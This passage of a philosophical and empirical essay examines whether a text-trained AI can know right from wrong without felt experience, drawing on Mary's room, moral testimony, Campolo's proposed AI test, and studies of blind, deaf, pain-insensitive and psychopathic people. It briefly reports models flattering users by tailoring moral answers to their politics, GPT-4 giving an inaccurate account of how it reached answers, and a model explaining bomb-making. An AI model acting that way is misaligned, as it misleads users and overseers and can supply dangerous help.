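The quantity of data also doesn't show whether the information is relevant. A child learns very little about law, medicine or other people's countries in four years at home, whereas text includes measurements from instruments and the experience of millions of people. But a child sees how a frightened dog moves and how people's faces change when someone hurts them, in far more detail than most writers give. An adviser on the dangers of hot cars may do better with the text, while a robot that has to notice a dog in distress may do better with the child's visual experience. Vision isn't necessary for intelligence in general, because children born blind receive nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up to reason well, even about colour.

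The calculation shows how little language a child needs. Reading 20 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take about 150,000 years, yet most children speak fluently by age four. Unless inborn structure explains the whole difference, children must learn from experience some of what a machine learns from extra text.

What writers leave unsaid supports LeCun better than the number of bytes does. Grice's speakers do not tell listeners what they already know, and nearly everyone knows that a dog on the back seat is smaller than the car, or that a closed window stops a hand. Bender and Koller use four-legged dogs as an example of word frequency not matching the frequency of things, since writers seldom mention how many legs a dog has unless one is missing. The habit of omitting the obvious, which lets a model recover entailment from text, therefore also keeps much ordinary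 physical knowledge out of the text. The redundancy that Merrill and colleagues found in real writing reduces this gap, because people state more of the obvious than Grice's ideal speakers would.

Other knowledge is missing from text because people cannot put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and Ma and Narayanan describe it as information from physical experience. An experienced vet may recognize at a glance that a dog's panting is failing to cool it, but be unable to write down all the signs that showed this.

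## Arguments about whether moral knowledge needs felt experience

Reading about an overheating dog may not tell a system how overheating feels. Some people think this gap would undermine everything it said about right and wrong. Their argument has three premises:

1. To know that suffering is bad, one must know what suffering is like.
2. Nobody can learn what suffering is like from words alone.
3. A system trained only on text has only words to learn from, and no experiences of its own.

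Such a system therefore does not know that suffering is bad. If ethics starts from that knowledge, the system could recite moral conclusions without knowing that any of them are true.

Not all of ethics starts from the badness of suffering. Breaking a promise to a dead friend may cause no suffering, and many people would still call it wrong. But a reasoner that didn't know suffering was bad would miss the main reason not to leave a dog in a hot car.

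### A scientist who has never suffered

The best-known argument for the limits of words comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Jackson thought she would learn something new when she left the room and saw a ripe tomato, namely what it is like to see red.

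Now suppose that Mary has never had an unpleasant feeling of any kind. She has read how heat damages skin, which nerves respond, what burned people say and do, and how much they would give up for relief. If she then touched a hot oven shelf, the experience would probably not be just as she expected.

The example has to rule out every unpleasant feeling, because a person who had felt some of them could use those to imagine the others. Real people who cannot feel pain still feel fear and grief. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could picture the missing shade from the ones next to it. A system with no experiences would have no related feelings from which to imagine pain.

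David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary gains new abilities but no new information. After the burn she can recognise, remember and imagine the pain, much as someone who has read about swimming learns to swim by getting into the water. If they are right, her books left out no fact about pain. The missing abilities could still matter morally, because a person who can imagine a pain may realise that a procedure will hurt before anyone complains. A system without that ability would have to infer this from descriptions of similar procedures, and it would be most likely to go wrong where no such descriptions existed.

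Other philosophers reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. Similarly, Mary used to think of pain as the state that burned people are in, and now she can also think of it as *this* feeling. On this view, a text-trained system could know the same fact about the dog's distress as the owner, but in a different way.

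Jackson later gave up his conclusion from the Mary case that some facts are not physical. But both replies allow that something changes when she touches the shelf. Words probably cannot give a reader with no feelings everything that people mean by "knowing what pain is like". The argument also needs the claim that nobody can know that pain is bad without knowing what it is like.

### Knowing that, understanding why and caring

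Suppose that before Mary's accident, a nurse asks her whether a burned child should have morphine. Mary says yes, explaining that the child is in a state people desperately want to escape, the pain is doing the child no good, and morphine will relieve it. After burning her own hand, she would give the same answer and much the same explanation. If she didn't know before the accident that the child's pain was bad, it is hard to say what her first answer lacked.

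A defender of the argument could say that Mary knew only that people *treat* pain as bad. The philosopher Michael Huemer holds that if he puts a finger in a flame, he can see directly that something about the experience is bad. If badness is part of how pain feels, someone who has never felt pain has only second-hand evidence that pain is bad.

Second-hand evidence can be very good, though. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that kidney stones are awful, because patients say so and behave accordingly. Mary has testimony from far more people than any doctor does. So the premise looks too strong as a claim about knowing *that* suffering is bad.

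The claim that moral knowledge needs felt experience is more plausible when it is about understanding why pain is bad. Mary could say that pain is bad because people want it to stop. On Huemer's view, this explanation is backwards, since people want pain to stop because of how it feels. The difference could matter in unusual cases. Some patients on morphine report that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and someone has to decide whether they are still suffering. But people who have felt pain also disagree about such patients, so having felt it does not settle the question.

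Experience may also help with judging how much a pain matters. A text-trained system could learn this about humans from the trade-offs they make, such as what they pay or risk for relief, but dogs leave no such records. An owner who has felt unbearably hot can use that memory to judge how bad an overheated dog feels, though the owner may be wrong about how similar the dog's state is.

Knowing what pain feels like does not guarantee caring about the pain of others. A torturer has that knowledge and relies on it, and people with psychopathy can feel pain themselves while caring little about anyone else's. Giving a machine the experience of pain would therefore not be enough to make it kind.

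### Taking morality on another's word

Mary's witnesses give her reports of experience, such as "It was agony," and moral claims, such as "It is wrong to leave the dog there." Nobody finds it strange to take another person's word about an experience, but many philosophers are suspicious of accepting a moral claim on someone's word, which they call relying on moral testimony. A language model's training text contains enormous quantities of both. If moral testimony cannot pass on knowledge, a text-trained system would have to work out moral truths for itself from the reports of experience.

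In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with accepting moral claims on someone else's word. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Or testimony may transmit moral knowledge, but people should use their own moral understanding instead, or may damage their characters by deferring to others. Only the first two explanations would prevent a machine from learning moral truths by reading them. Damage to character is more of a worry for the machine's users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that, in morally significant situations, people tend to give more credit to language models' answers than to human ones.

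Understanding is also central to Hills's earlier paper, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) illustrates the difference between knowledge and understanding with a physics student who knows a formula but doesn't understand why it adds at a certain point instead of subtracting. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) explains that, for Hills, moral understanding consists of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. A person who has merely heard that leaving a dog in a hot car is wrong may be unable to judge the case of a rabbit in a greenhouse, or of the same dog in the car in January, but someone who understands the reason can work out both.

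Feeling is not one of these abilities. A text-trained system would seem to have them if it could explain the case of the dog, respond sensibly to a point about open windows and work out what to do about the rabbit. Sliwa objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to achieving moral understanding. In Sliwa's view, moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. A person might need to lose a parent before they could tell what a grieving friend needs from them. Experience would then be an important route to the ability, but not necessarily the only one. Someone who had read a thousand memoirs of grief might get some of the way.

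Even if testimony gives moral knowledge without understanding, it may be worth having. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that moral understanding has a connection to virtue that knowledge alone lacks, and that nobody acquires understanding just by taking another's word. But it denies that this makes relying on testimony bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored a reliable source. This seems right for the owner in the car park, since the dog is equally safe whether its owner understands the advice or just follows it.

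The owner may deserve less credit, however. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that Hills and Sarah McGrath both think moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. A Kantian could likewise object that acting because somebody said so is not acting out of duty. In *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Altepeter quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one.

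A language model has access to the conflicting moral views of millions of people, and it may adopt whichever view its user seems to hold. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes work by Simmons in which models adjusted their moral justifications to the political identity suggested by a prompt, which Simmons called "moral mimicry". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the principles that models state and their judgements of concrete cases. Those experiments used older models, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still counts such systems' failures as evidence against robust moral competence. A good explanation is weak evidence that a system understands if it would have explained the opposite just as well to someone else.

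### Feeling, reason and convention

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement rests on feeling. Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and that we call an act vicious because of the disapproval we feel when we think about it. If a moral judgement consists of such a feeling, a system without feelings makes no moral judgements and can only predict what beings with feelings would judge.

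That might be enough for an adviser. Hume compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which he thought depended on the perceiver. A colour-blind person can use an instrument to find out which tomatoes are red, even though "red" means, roughly, what looks red to most people. If "cruel" similarly means what well-informed people would disapprove of in a certain way, a system could learn which acts are cruel from the written record of their disapproval. It would have the most trouble with acts so new that nobody had reacted to them yet.

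Adam Smith's sentimentalism offers some support to both sides. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he pointed out that we can't sense what a man on the rack feels, so we have to imagine ourselves in his place. He also thought that we respond more to a person's situation than to the emotion they show, which is why we can blush for someone who doesn't notice his own rudeness. Text describes situations well, which is encouraging for a system trained on it. But Smith also believed that the imagination copies our own past sensations, and a text-trained system has had no sensations.

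Rationalists hold that moral judgement rests on reasons open to any thinker. Kant meant his moral law to bind every rational being, human or not. He described a man whose own sorrows have extinguished his sympathy but who still helps others out of duty, and he thought this motive gave the man's action its moral worth. A text-trained reasoner could follow Kant's argument against false promises. If everybody made them whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe a promise, and the practice the liar relies on would collapse. To see this, the reasoner needs to know how promises work, which it could learn from text without ever having been hurt by a broken one.

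Some rationalist arguments still depend on experience. Thomas Nagel argued that if my pain gives me a reason to stop it, then anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to stop it. The step from my pain to other people's takes reasoning, which a machine might do as well as a person. But I seem to have learned from being in pain that my pain gives me a reason to stop it. A machine would have to take that premise from other people's reports, as Mary did.

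Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that values such as fairness are "social objects" that a society builds up over its history. In their account, a child learns what fairness is by picking up the norms around the word, and a language model can do something similar with a huge collection of text. They argue that lacking a body is almost an advantage, because each body has its own experience, whereas a model of a society's values should reflect what people share. They conclude that language models already grasp morality "in concept" before developers train them to behave well. They admit that a model will miss communities whose traditions are mostly oral, and that the society it copies is unjust.

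However, knowing what a society means by "fair" is different from knowing what is fair. Pock and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model whose answer is that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that, before correcting the model, we might treat its answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society. Such evidence is useful to a sociologist, but someone seeking moral advice needs a standard by which the answer is a mistake. Reflecting society accurately can't be that standard, because a model can meet it by repeating a bad opinion.

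### Six factors and one test

Campolo began with the fact that some people behave altruistically and asked what causes it. He listed six factors:

- **First-person experience.** People feel pleasure and pain. Without these, he thought, they would hardly consider anyone else's.
- **Theory of mind.** People can work out what others think and feel, and so what is good or bad for them.
- **Empathy.** Other people's feelings produce good or bad feelings in the observer.
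- **Social and cultural drives.** People want those around them to think well of them.
- **Game-theoretical reasoning.** Cooperation is sometimes the best way for someone to get what they want.
- **Moral reasoning.** People act on beliefs about what is right, which may come from religious teaching or from asking what matters most.

Some moral feelings have a biological history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that an inherited concern for others can evolve when it helps to spread the genes that produce it. A language model has not inherited such a concern through evolution. It might learn theory of mind and game theory from text, but game theory gives little reason to protect a dog, which cannot return a favour or punish a careless owner.

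Campolo's hope therefore rests mainly on moral reasoning. He thinks whether this is enough depends on what makes moral claims true. If human feelings and attitudes make them true, then the other factors are driving our moral reasoning, and a mind with different feelings should reach different conclusions. If objective features of the world make them true at least in part, as his conjecture assumes, then different rational minds, including a machine without feelings, should reach overlapping conclusions.

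This last step has a gap. "Objective" here means independent of opinion, and a fact can be independent of opinion even if some kinds of mind can't recognise it. The badness of pain might be objective, yet only creatures who have been in pain might be able to recognise it. Campolo needs to rule this out or show that testimony makes up for the missing experience.

He proposed testing the conjecture by building an AI that decides how to act by asking itself whether anything in the world is valuable. If it decided that conscious experience matters and, for example, that a world with less suffering is better than one with more, the conjecture would probably be correct. Agreement among several AIs with different designs and initial knowledge would make it more likely. He called an AI that concludes that nothing is valuable the default failure. If many varied AIs concluded this, he thought we should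 accept that morality is subjective and that a mind needs some of the other factors to develop it.

But AIs without experience might produce that result because they lack the means of detecting value, just as a panel of people who had never seen colour, and who trusted only their own observations, might conclude that there are no colours. The test could not distinguish a world where nothing is objectively valuable from one where objective value exists but can be detected only through feeling.

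Campolo also suggested that uncertainty might rescue an AI that leaned towards nihilism, the view that nothing matters. Suppose it gives probability *n* to nihilism, *p* to the view that suffering is bad and *q* to the view that suffering is good, and that the last two attach equal weight to each unit of suffering. The expected value of preventing one unit is

*n* × 0 + *p* × 1 + *q* × (−1) = *p* − *q*

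so nihilism drops out. Even if *n* is 0.98, the AI should prevent suffering as long as *p* is 0.015 and *q* is 0.005. If *p* and *q* are equal, though, it has no reason to prefer either. Anyone who has suffered will think *p* obviously larger. A system that has never felt anything needs some other reason to think so, and the obvious one is that everybody who has suffered says it is bad.

### Whether a reader of human ethics can be an independent witness

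This dependence on human reports weakens the test. Suppose a model trained on human moral writing has a 95% chance of saying that suffering matters if morality is objective, and a 90% chance if it isn't, since either way its training data includes countless people who say so. If the model says that suffering matters, this multiplies the odds that morality is objective by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Asking ten models trained on much the same books adds little.

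A commenter on Campolo's *Free agents* (2023) said that an agent without access to human moral intuitions would be less informed than a human philosopher but more objective, and that building it on a language model would give it indirect access to those intuitions. Campolo replied that he would ideally like an agent in a more objective position than a human philosopher, but that language models might be the only efficient way to build one.

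In an August 2025 post, *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*, Campolo imagines an agent that can press a button to spare itself great suffering, and then one that can press it to spare a stranger. He argues that an agent that knows what suffering feels like, and knows that others feel it too, has similar grounds for pressing the button in both cases. This claim is narrower than his 2021 conjecture, which did not require subjective experience. He thinks some agents without consciousness might also act morally, but his main argument now starts from an agent with felt experience.

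In April 2026 he published *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*, an informal trial of something like his test. He asked several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, to reason impartially from evidence about what matters. In the 20 to 30 exchanges he collected, they tended to answer that some things do matter, and they based this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness, even when he had them also argue for nihilism and compare the two cases. One model, a version of Mistral 24B with few restrictions, would explain how to build a bomb but gave much the same answers about ethics, which is some evidence that safety training isn't the main cause of those answers.

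It doesn't show that the answers are independent of the text the models were trained on. The bare question "Does anything matter?" tended to produce nihilistic or existentialist replies. He takes the contrast as a sign that the models reason when asked to, rather than just repeating the most common opinion. But asking a model to be rational and impartial may also lead it to answer like writers who describe themselves that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* quotes a description of language models "as a superposition of perspectives", and if that description is right, different questions should bring out different answers. He considers several explanations of this kind and finds it most convincing that the models give an average ethicist's view, though he doubts that this fully explains the answers.

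He has since proposed a cleaner experiment, in which developers would train a new model on text without ethical philosophy or politics, teach it to reason using problems unrelated to ethics, and then ask it what matters. So far he has tried only the questioning stage, on a commercial model that had received the usual moral training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it too concluded that suffering is bad.

Even the filtered model would be hard to keep independent, because moral opinion also appears outside philosophy books. A vet's leaflet might describe heatstroke as a horrible death, and a newspaper might describe the owner as heartless. If developers removed every sentence like these, they would also remove most of the text from which a machine without feelings could learn how bad heatstroke is. They could keep plain descriptions of behaviour, such as how hard an animal struggles to escape, and test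 whether the model concluded from these alone that someone ought to let it out. That would be much stronger evidence of independent moral reasoning than the same conclusion from a model trained on the leaflet.

Disagreement with the training text would also be informative. Campolo describes his problem as building an AI in the year 1500 that could convincingly explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea, when many people around it think the opposite. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* similarly expects capable systems to learn basically all human concepts and then "correct" them by finding more coherent explanations. Researchers could test this by asking a model trained only on text from before 1500 about witch hunts. If it condemned them, researchers would still have to check that it hadn't taken the objection from a dissenting author, and that it wouldn't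 defend the hunts just as fluently to someone who supported them.

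## What people learn from words about things they never experienced

Some people are born without sight, hearing or the ability to feel pain, and grow up among people who have all three. A woman born blind has never seen a banana, but people have talked to her about bananas all her life. If she knows what they look like, she learned it from words, from her other senses or by inferring it from what else she knows. Psychologists treat cases like hers as natural experiments because one source of experience is missing while language remains. These cases let them test some of what Jackson could only imagine about Mary.

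### Colour words without colour

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation would enable a blind person to understand colour. They might learn to say correctly that marigolds are yellow and still believe that yellow is a texture.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman tested this kind of claim in *Language and Experience* (1985), which follows how blind children learn to talk, above all a girl called Kelli. At four, Kelli knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. She also knew that physical objects have colours while ideas do not, and that only eyes can detect colour. When somebody told her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tipped back their heads. She took "look" to mean feeling with her hands when it applied to her, but she knew that other people look with their eyes.

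Kelli was one child, so her case shows only that such knowledge is possible. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile. They then correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

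They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using the labels that sighted people gave their piles. If *N* people label an animal's pile and *n*ᵢ of them use word *i*, the score is

Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

which is the chance that two labels picked at random are the same. If eight people out of ten say "white" and two say "grey", the score is 58/90, or about 0.64.

| Feature | Ease of putting into words | Agreement between blind and sighted groups |
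|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest part of appearance to describe. This suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings, but can't infer the colour of swans from knowing that they are birds.

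The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same method made blind participants more accurate about sharks. 55% of them correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while three-quarters of sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

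Inferring an animal's appearance from its kind left out a lot of detail. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. Individual blind participants matched the online group's size ranking on about 50% of comparisons, compared with 81% for sighted participants in the laboratory. The blind participants, whom the researchers recruited at a convention, averaged more than 15 years of education, so less educated blind people might know less.

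Locke could still reply that blind people can connect "round" to shapes they have felt, but have no experience of colour to connect to "white". Kim and colleagues could not rule this out.

### Why a stop sign is red

A blind person may have trouble remembering which colour goes with which object but still understand why objects have colours. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested these two kinds of knowledge separately with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants named yellow as a common colour for a banana, while almost all the sighted participants did.

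The groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books. They also had similar expectations about objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that its inhabitants used for power. The researchers had invented these objects, so nobody could have memorized the answers. About half of each group attributed the colours of things like stop signs to convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see.

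Medical Xpress's *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) describes blind participants who said that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat. They were wrong about the colour, but their reasoning about sunlight was sound. They could work out that a car with a dark interior will get hotter in the sun, but someone would have to tell them whether a particular car's interior is dark.

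People can also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups.

For *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, where extra colours helped only one of the two serve its purpose. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's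 estimates. Asked to explain their answers, sighted people tended to recall a book they owned, while one blind participant reasoned that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

Hauptman and colleagues gave the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, and like them, it gave more colours to the objects that needed them. But its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than either group's. Its explanation for instruction manuals began "Most I've seen", although it had seen none, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

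The comparison is also weakened because GPT-4 may not have learned from text alone. OpenAI presented it as a model that could accept images and has not published what this version was trained on. Newer flagship models are even less suitable because they also learn from images.

### How far patterns in words go

People might also learn what things look like from which words occur together, without reasoning about kinds or causes. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, raised this possibility in reply to the animal study. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued that such patterns do not help with the typical colours of animals. That would explain why the blind participants did so badly on those colours, and it fits Grice's point that people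 tend to leave the obvious unsaid.

Associations between colours and other qualities are better evidence that people learn from word patterns. Many people born blind agree that red is hot and blue is cold. In *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan tested whether a simple statistical model could predict people's ratings of nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. They took ratings by 12 blind and 20 sighted New Zealanders and added ratings by 130 sighted Americans.

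The model learned only from a collection of English fiction. It gives every word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. To find where blue falls between cold and hot, the researchers subtracted the vector for "cold" from the one for "hot" and measured how closely "blue" pointed in the resulting direction:

cos(hot − cold, blue)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word vectors are (3, 1) for hot, (1, 3) for cold, (2, 1) for red and (1, 2) for blue. Then hot − cold is (2, −2). The cosine of the angle between this vector and red's is about 0.32, and for blue's it is about −0.32, so red falls on the hot side and blue on the cold side. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

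These positions predicted both groups' ratings, with a standardized effect of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people (0 would mean no relationship). Word patterns therefore contain some of what blind people know about colour, but an effect of this size leaves most of the variation in their ratings unexplained.

van Paridon and Lupyan then looked for the source of the associations by deleting sentences and training the model again. Sentences that contained both a colour and a quality, such as "his lips were blue with cold", made up only 1% of the text, and deleting them made no real difference. The researchers had also asked people for a word that links each pair, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Deleting every sentence with one of these linking words weakened the predictions substantially. It also removed 31% of the text, but that can't be the whole reason, because another deletion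 removed 80% and did less damage. "Blue" and "cold" had apparently become connected mostly because each occurs near "ice", without any sentence having to state the connection.

*Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* points out that a model with no mechanism for drawing inferences can still contain the results of inference, because it picks them up from patterns in what people write. A model that correctly answers a question about ripe tomatoes may therefore be relying on associations in text by writers who reasoned about ripeness, rather than making the inference itself.

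Blind people's associations with colours are often weaker than sighted people's. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain studies suggesting that blind and sighted people share a form of colour knowledge that comes from language, and that sighted people also have a sensory form.

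### Other people's beliefs

Ethical reasoning requires knowledge of minds more than knowledge of objects. Suppose a parent leaves a child in a car, wrongly believing it will stay cool. Anyone who wants to judge or warn that parent has to recognize the false belief. Psychologists test this ability, which is part of theory of mind, with stories in which a character puts something in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A child who says the character will look in the old place understands that people can believe what isn't true.

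Blindness could make it harder to learn to understand other people's minds. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, drawing on work by Marina Bedny and colleagues, notes that blind children cannot watch faces and movements for signs of what people think. It also notes that blindness changes children's own mental lives, which they might otherwise use as a guide to other people's.

In 2009 Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe scanned the brains of adults blind from birth while they listened to stories about what people believed, including beliefs that came from seeing something. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* reports that the same brain regions responded in blind and sighted adults, including an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Similar brain activity doesn't guarantee equally good judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with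 the idea that blind people understand minds in a quite different, makeshift way.

Studies of theory of mind in visually impaired children have had conflicting results. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no deficit when the tasks were verbal, though many of its participants were older and might have outgrown an early delay. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 sighted children aged seven to ten with 33 legally blind and 23 totally blind children. The totally blind children scored significantly lower than the sighted children on false-belief tasks. The size of the gap depended on verbal ability, as one would expect if blind children learn about minds largely through language. A delay at eight is also compatible with the normal results in adults.

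Deaf people who grow up without a full language are the opposite case. They can watch what people do but have little access to what anyone says about thoughts. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign are often in this position. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that these children are late to understand false beliefs, even on tasks that use as few words as possible, so their difficulty is not just in following the question.

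In Nicaragua, deaf children at new special schools began to create a sign language in the late 1970s, and later pupils developed it further. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) spent two years following adults and adolescents who used the language. Adults who had learned an early form of it as children used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief task that used very little language. Those whose language grew over the two years also improved at understanding false beliefs. The adults had already lived among other people for decades, so a lack of social experience alone is unlikely to explain their failure.

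Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, similarly found that years of watching other people had not been enough for a group of deaf adults to understand false beliefs. These adults communicate with gestures that they and their families invented. For false beliefs at least, people seem to learn more from language about minds than from watching others, which is encouraging for a system that learns from novels, letters and court reports.

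Some of the evidence from deaf people is less clear. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reviews a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on advanced tasks such as understanding sarcasm and double bluff. Neither the deaf participants' signing ability nor the age at which they had learned to sign predicted their scores. But the test was probably written, and the analysis included people who had failed the control questions, so poor reading may explain some of the difference.

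Language deprivation takes away social experience as well as information. A child who can't follow a conversation misses quarrels, apologies and the chance to ask what somebody meant. The Nicaraguan signers learned their new words by talking to each other, and none of these studies shows what they would have learned from transcripts.

### Pain that someone has never felt

Some people are born unable to feel pain because of a very rare inherited condition. They resemble Mary more closely than anyone else in this literature, although they have other unpleasant feelings.

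Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer asked about a dozen people born unable to feel pain to judge other people's pain (*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, 2006). When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally. The patients were also about as good at recognizing pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and felt less distress. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but the researchers did not find this relationship in the comparison group.

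People who had never felt pain judged how much an injury would hurt as well as anyone when they were given a description. When they had to judge the pain by looking at the event, they tended to underestimate it. This is roughly the difference between advising on a case and finding its facts. They might also underestimate the pain of a dog that suffers quietly. The description tasks are closer to what a language model does, but the patients could have answered some of them from memory, because they had spent their lives hearing which injuries hurt.

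Danziger and colleagues scanned patients' brains in a second study in 2009. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that seeing other people's pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both patients and comparison participants. These regions also respond when people are in pain themselves. Among the patients, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in other regions near the midline of the brain.

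*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* offers two explanations that don't require the patients to have shared a feeling they had never had. The patients also used other prefrontal areas, so they may have worked out what the victim was going through, and the insula and cingulate may respond to anything important rather than to pain in particular. *Pain suffering and the self* also attributes such reactions to inference, and notes that people who can't feel pain are still distressed by pictures of bodily damage. So even if they reach their judgement by reasoning, the result upsets them, and it might not upset a machine.

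### Knowing the rules without much concern

People with psychopathy typically have little empathy, guilt or remorse, but they hear the same moral talk as everyone around them. If moral knowledge depends on those feelings, they should have trouble telling right from wrong.

The usual test is whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from broken conventions. Most children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because of the rule. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, James Blair found that psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as psychopathic struggled to distinguish the two. They tended to call everything wrong even if the rules allowed it, and Blair suspected that they wanted to appear reformed.

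Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) designed a version of the task in which nobody could score well by calling every act a moral violation. They told 109 prison inmates in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations. The inmates' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

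In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. They found that all three groups showed the same pattern of judgements. Each group found it less acceptable to cause the harm by physical contact than without it.

Other experiments give different results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists several in which psychopathic people were more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. According to its title, high levels of these traits change what people choose to do, but not what they judge to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and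 unusual moral judgements.

Someone could do well on these tests by knowing what other people disapprove of. In an experiment described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some participants said whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is related both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's. People with psychopathy may therefore have somewhat impaired moral knowledge, but their moral concern is far more impaired. This resembles Garcia's worry about an AI that understands morality and isn't moved by it.

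Psychopathy is a weak test of the claim that moral knowledge needs feeling, because it reduces some emotions but removes few of them completely. People with psychopathy can be angry, bored or in pain, and they know from experience what it is like to want something to stop.

### One missing channel at a time

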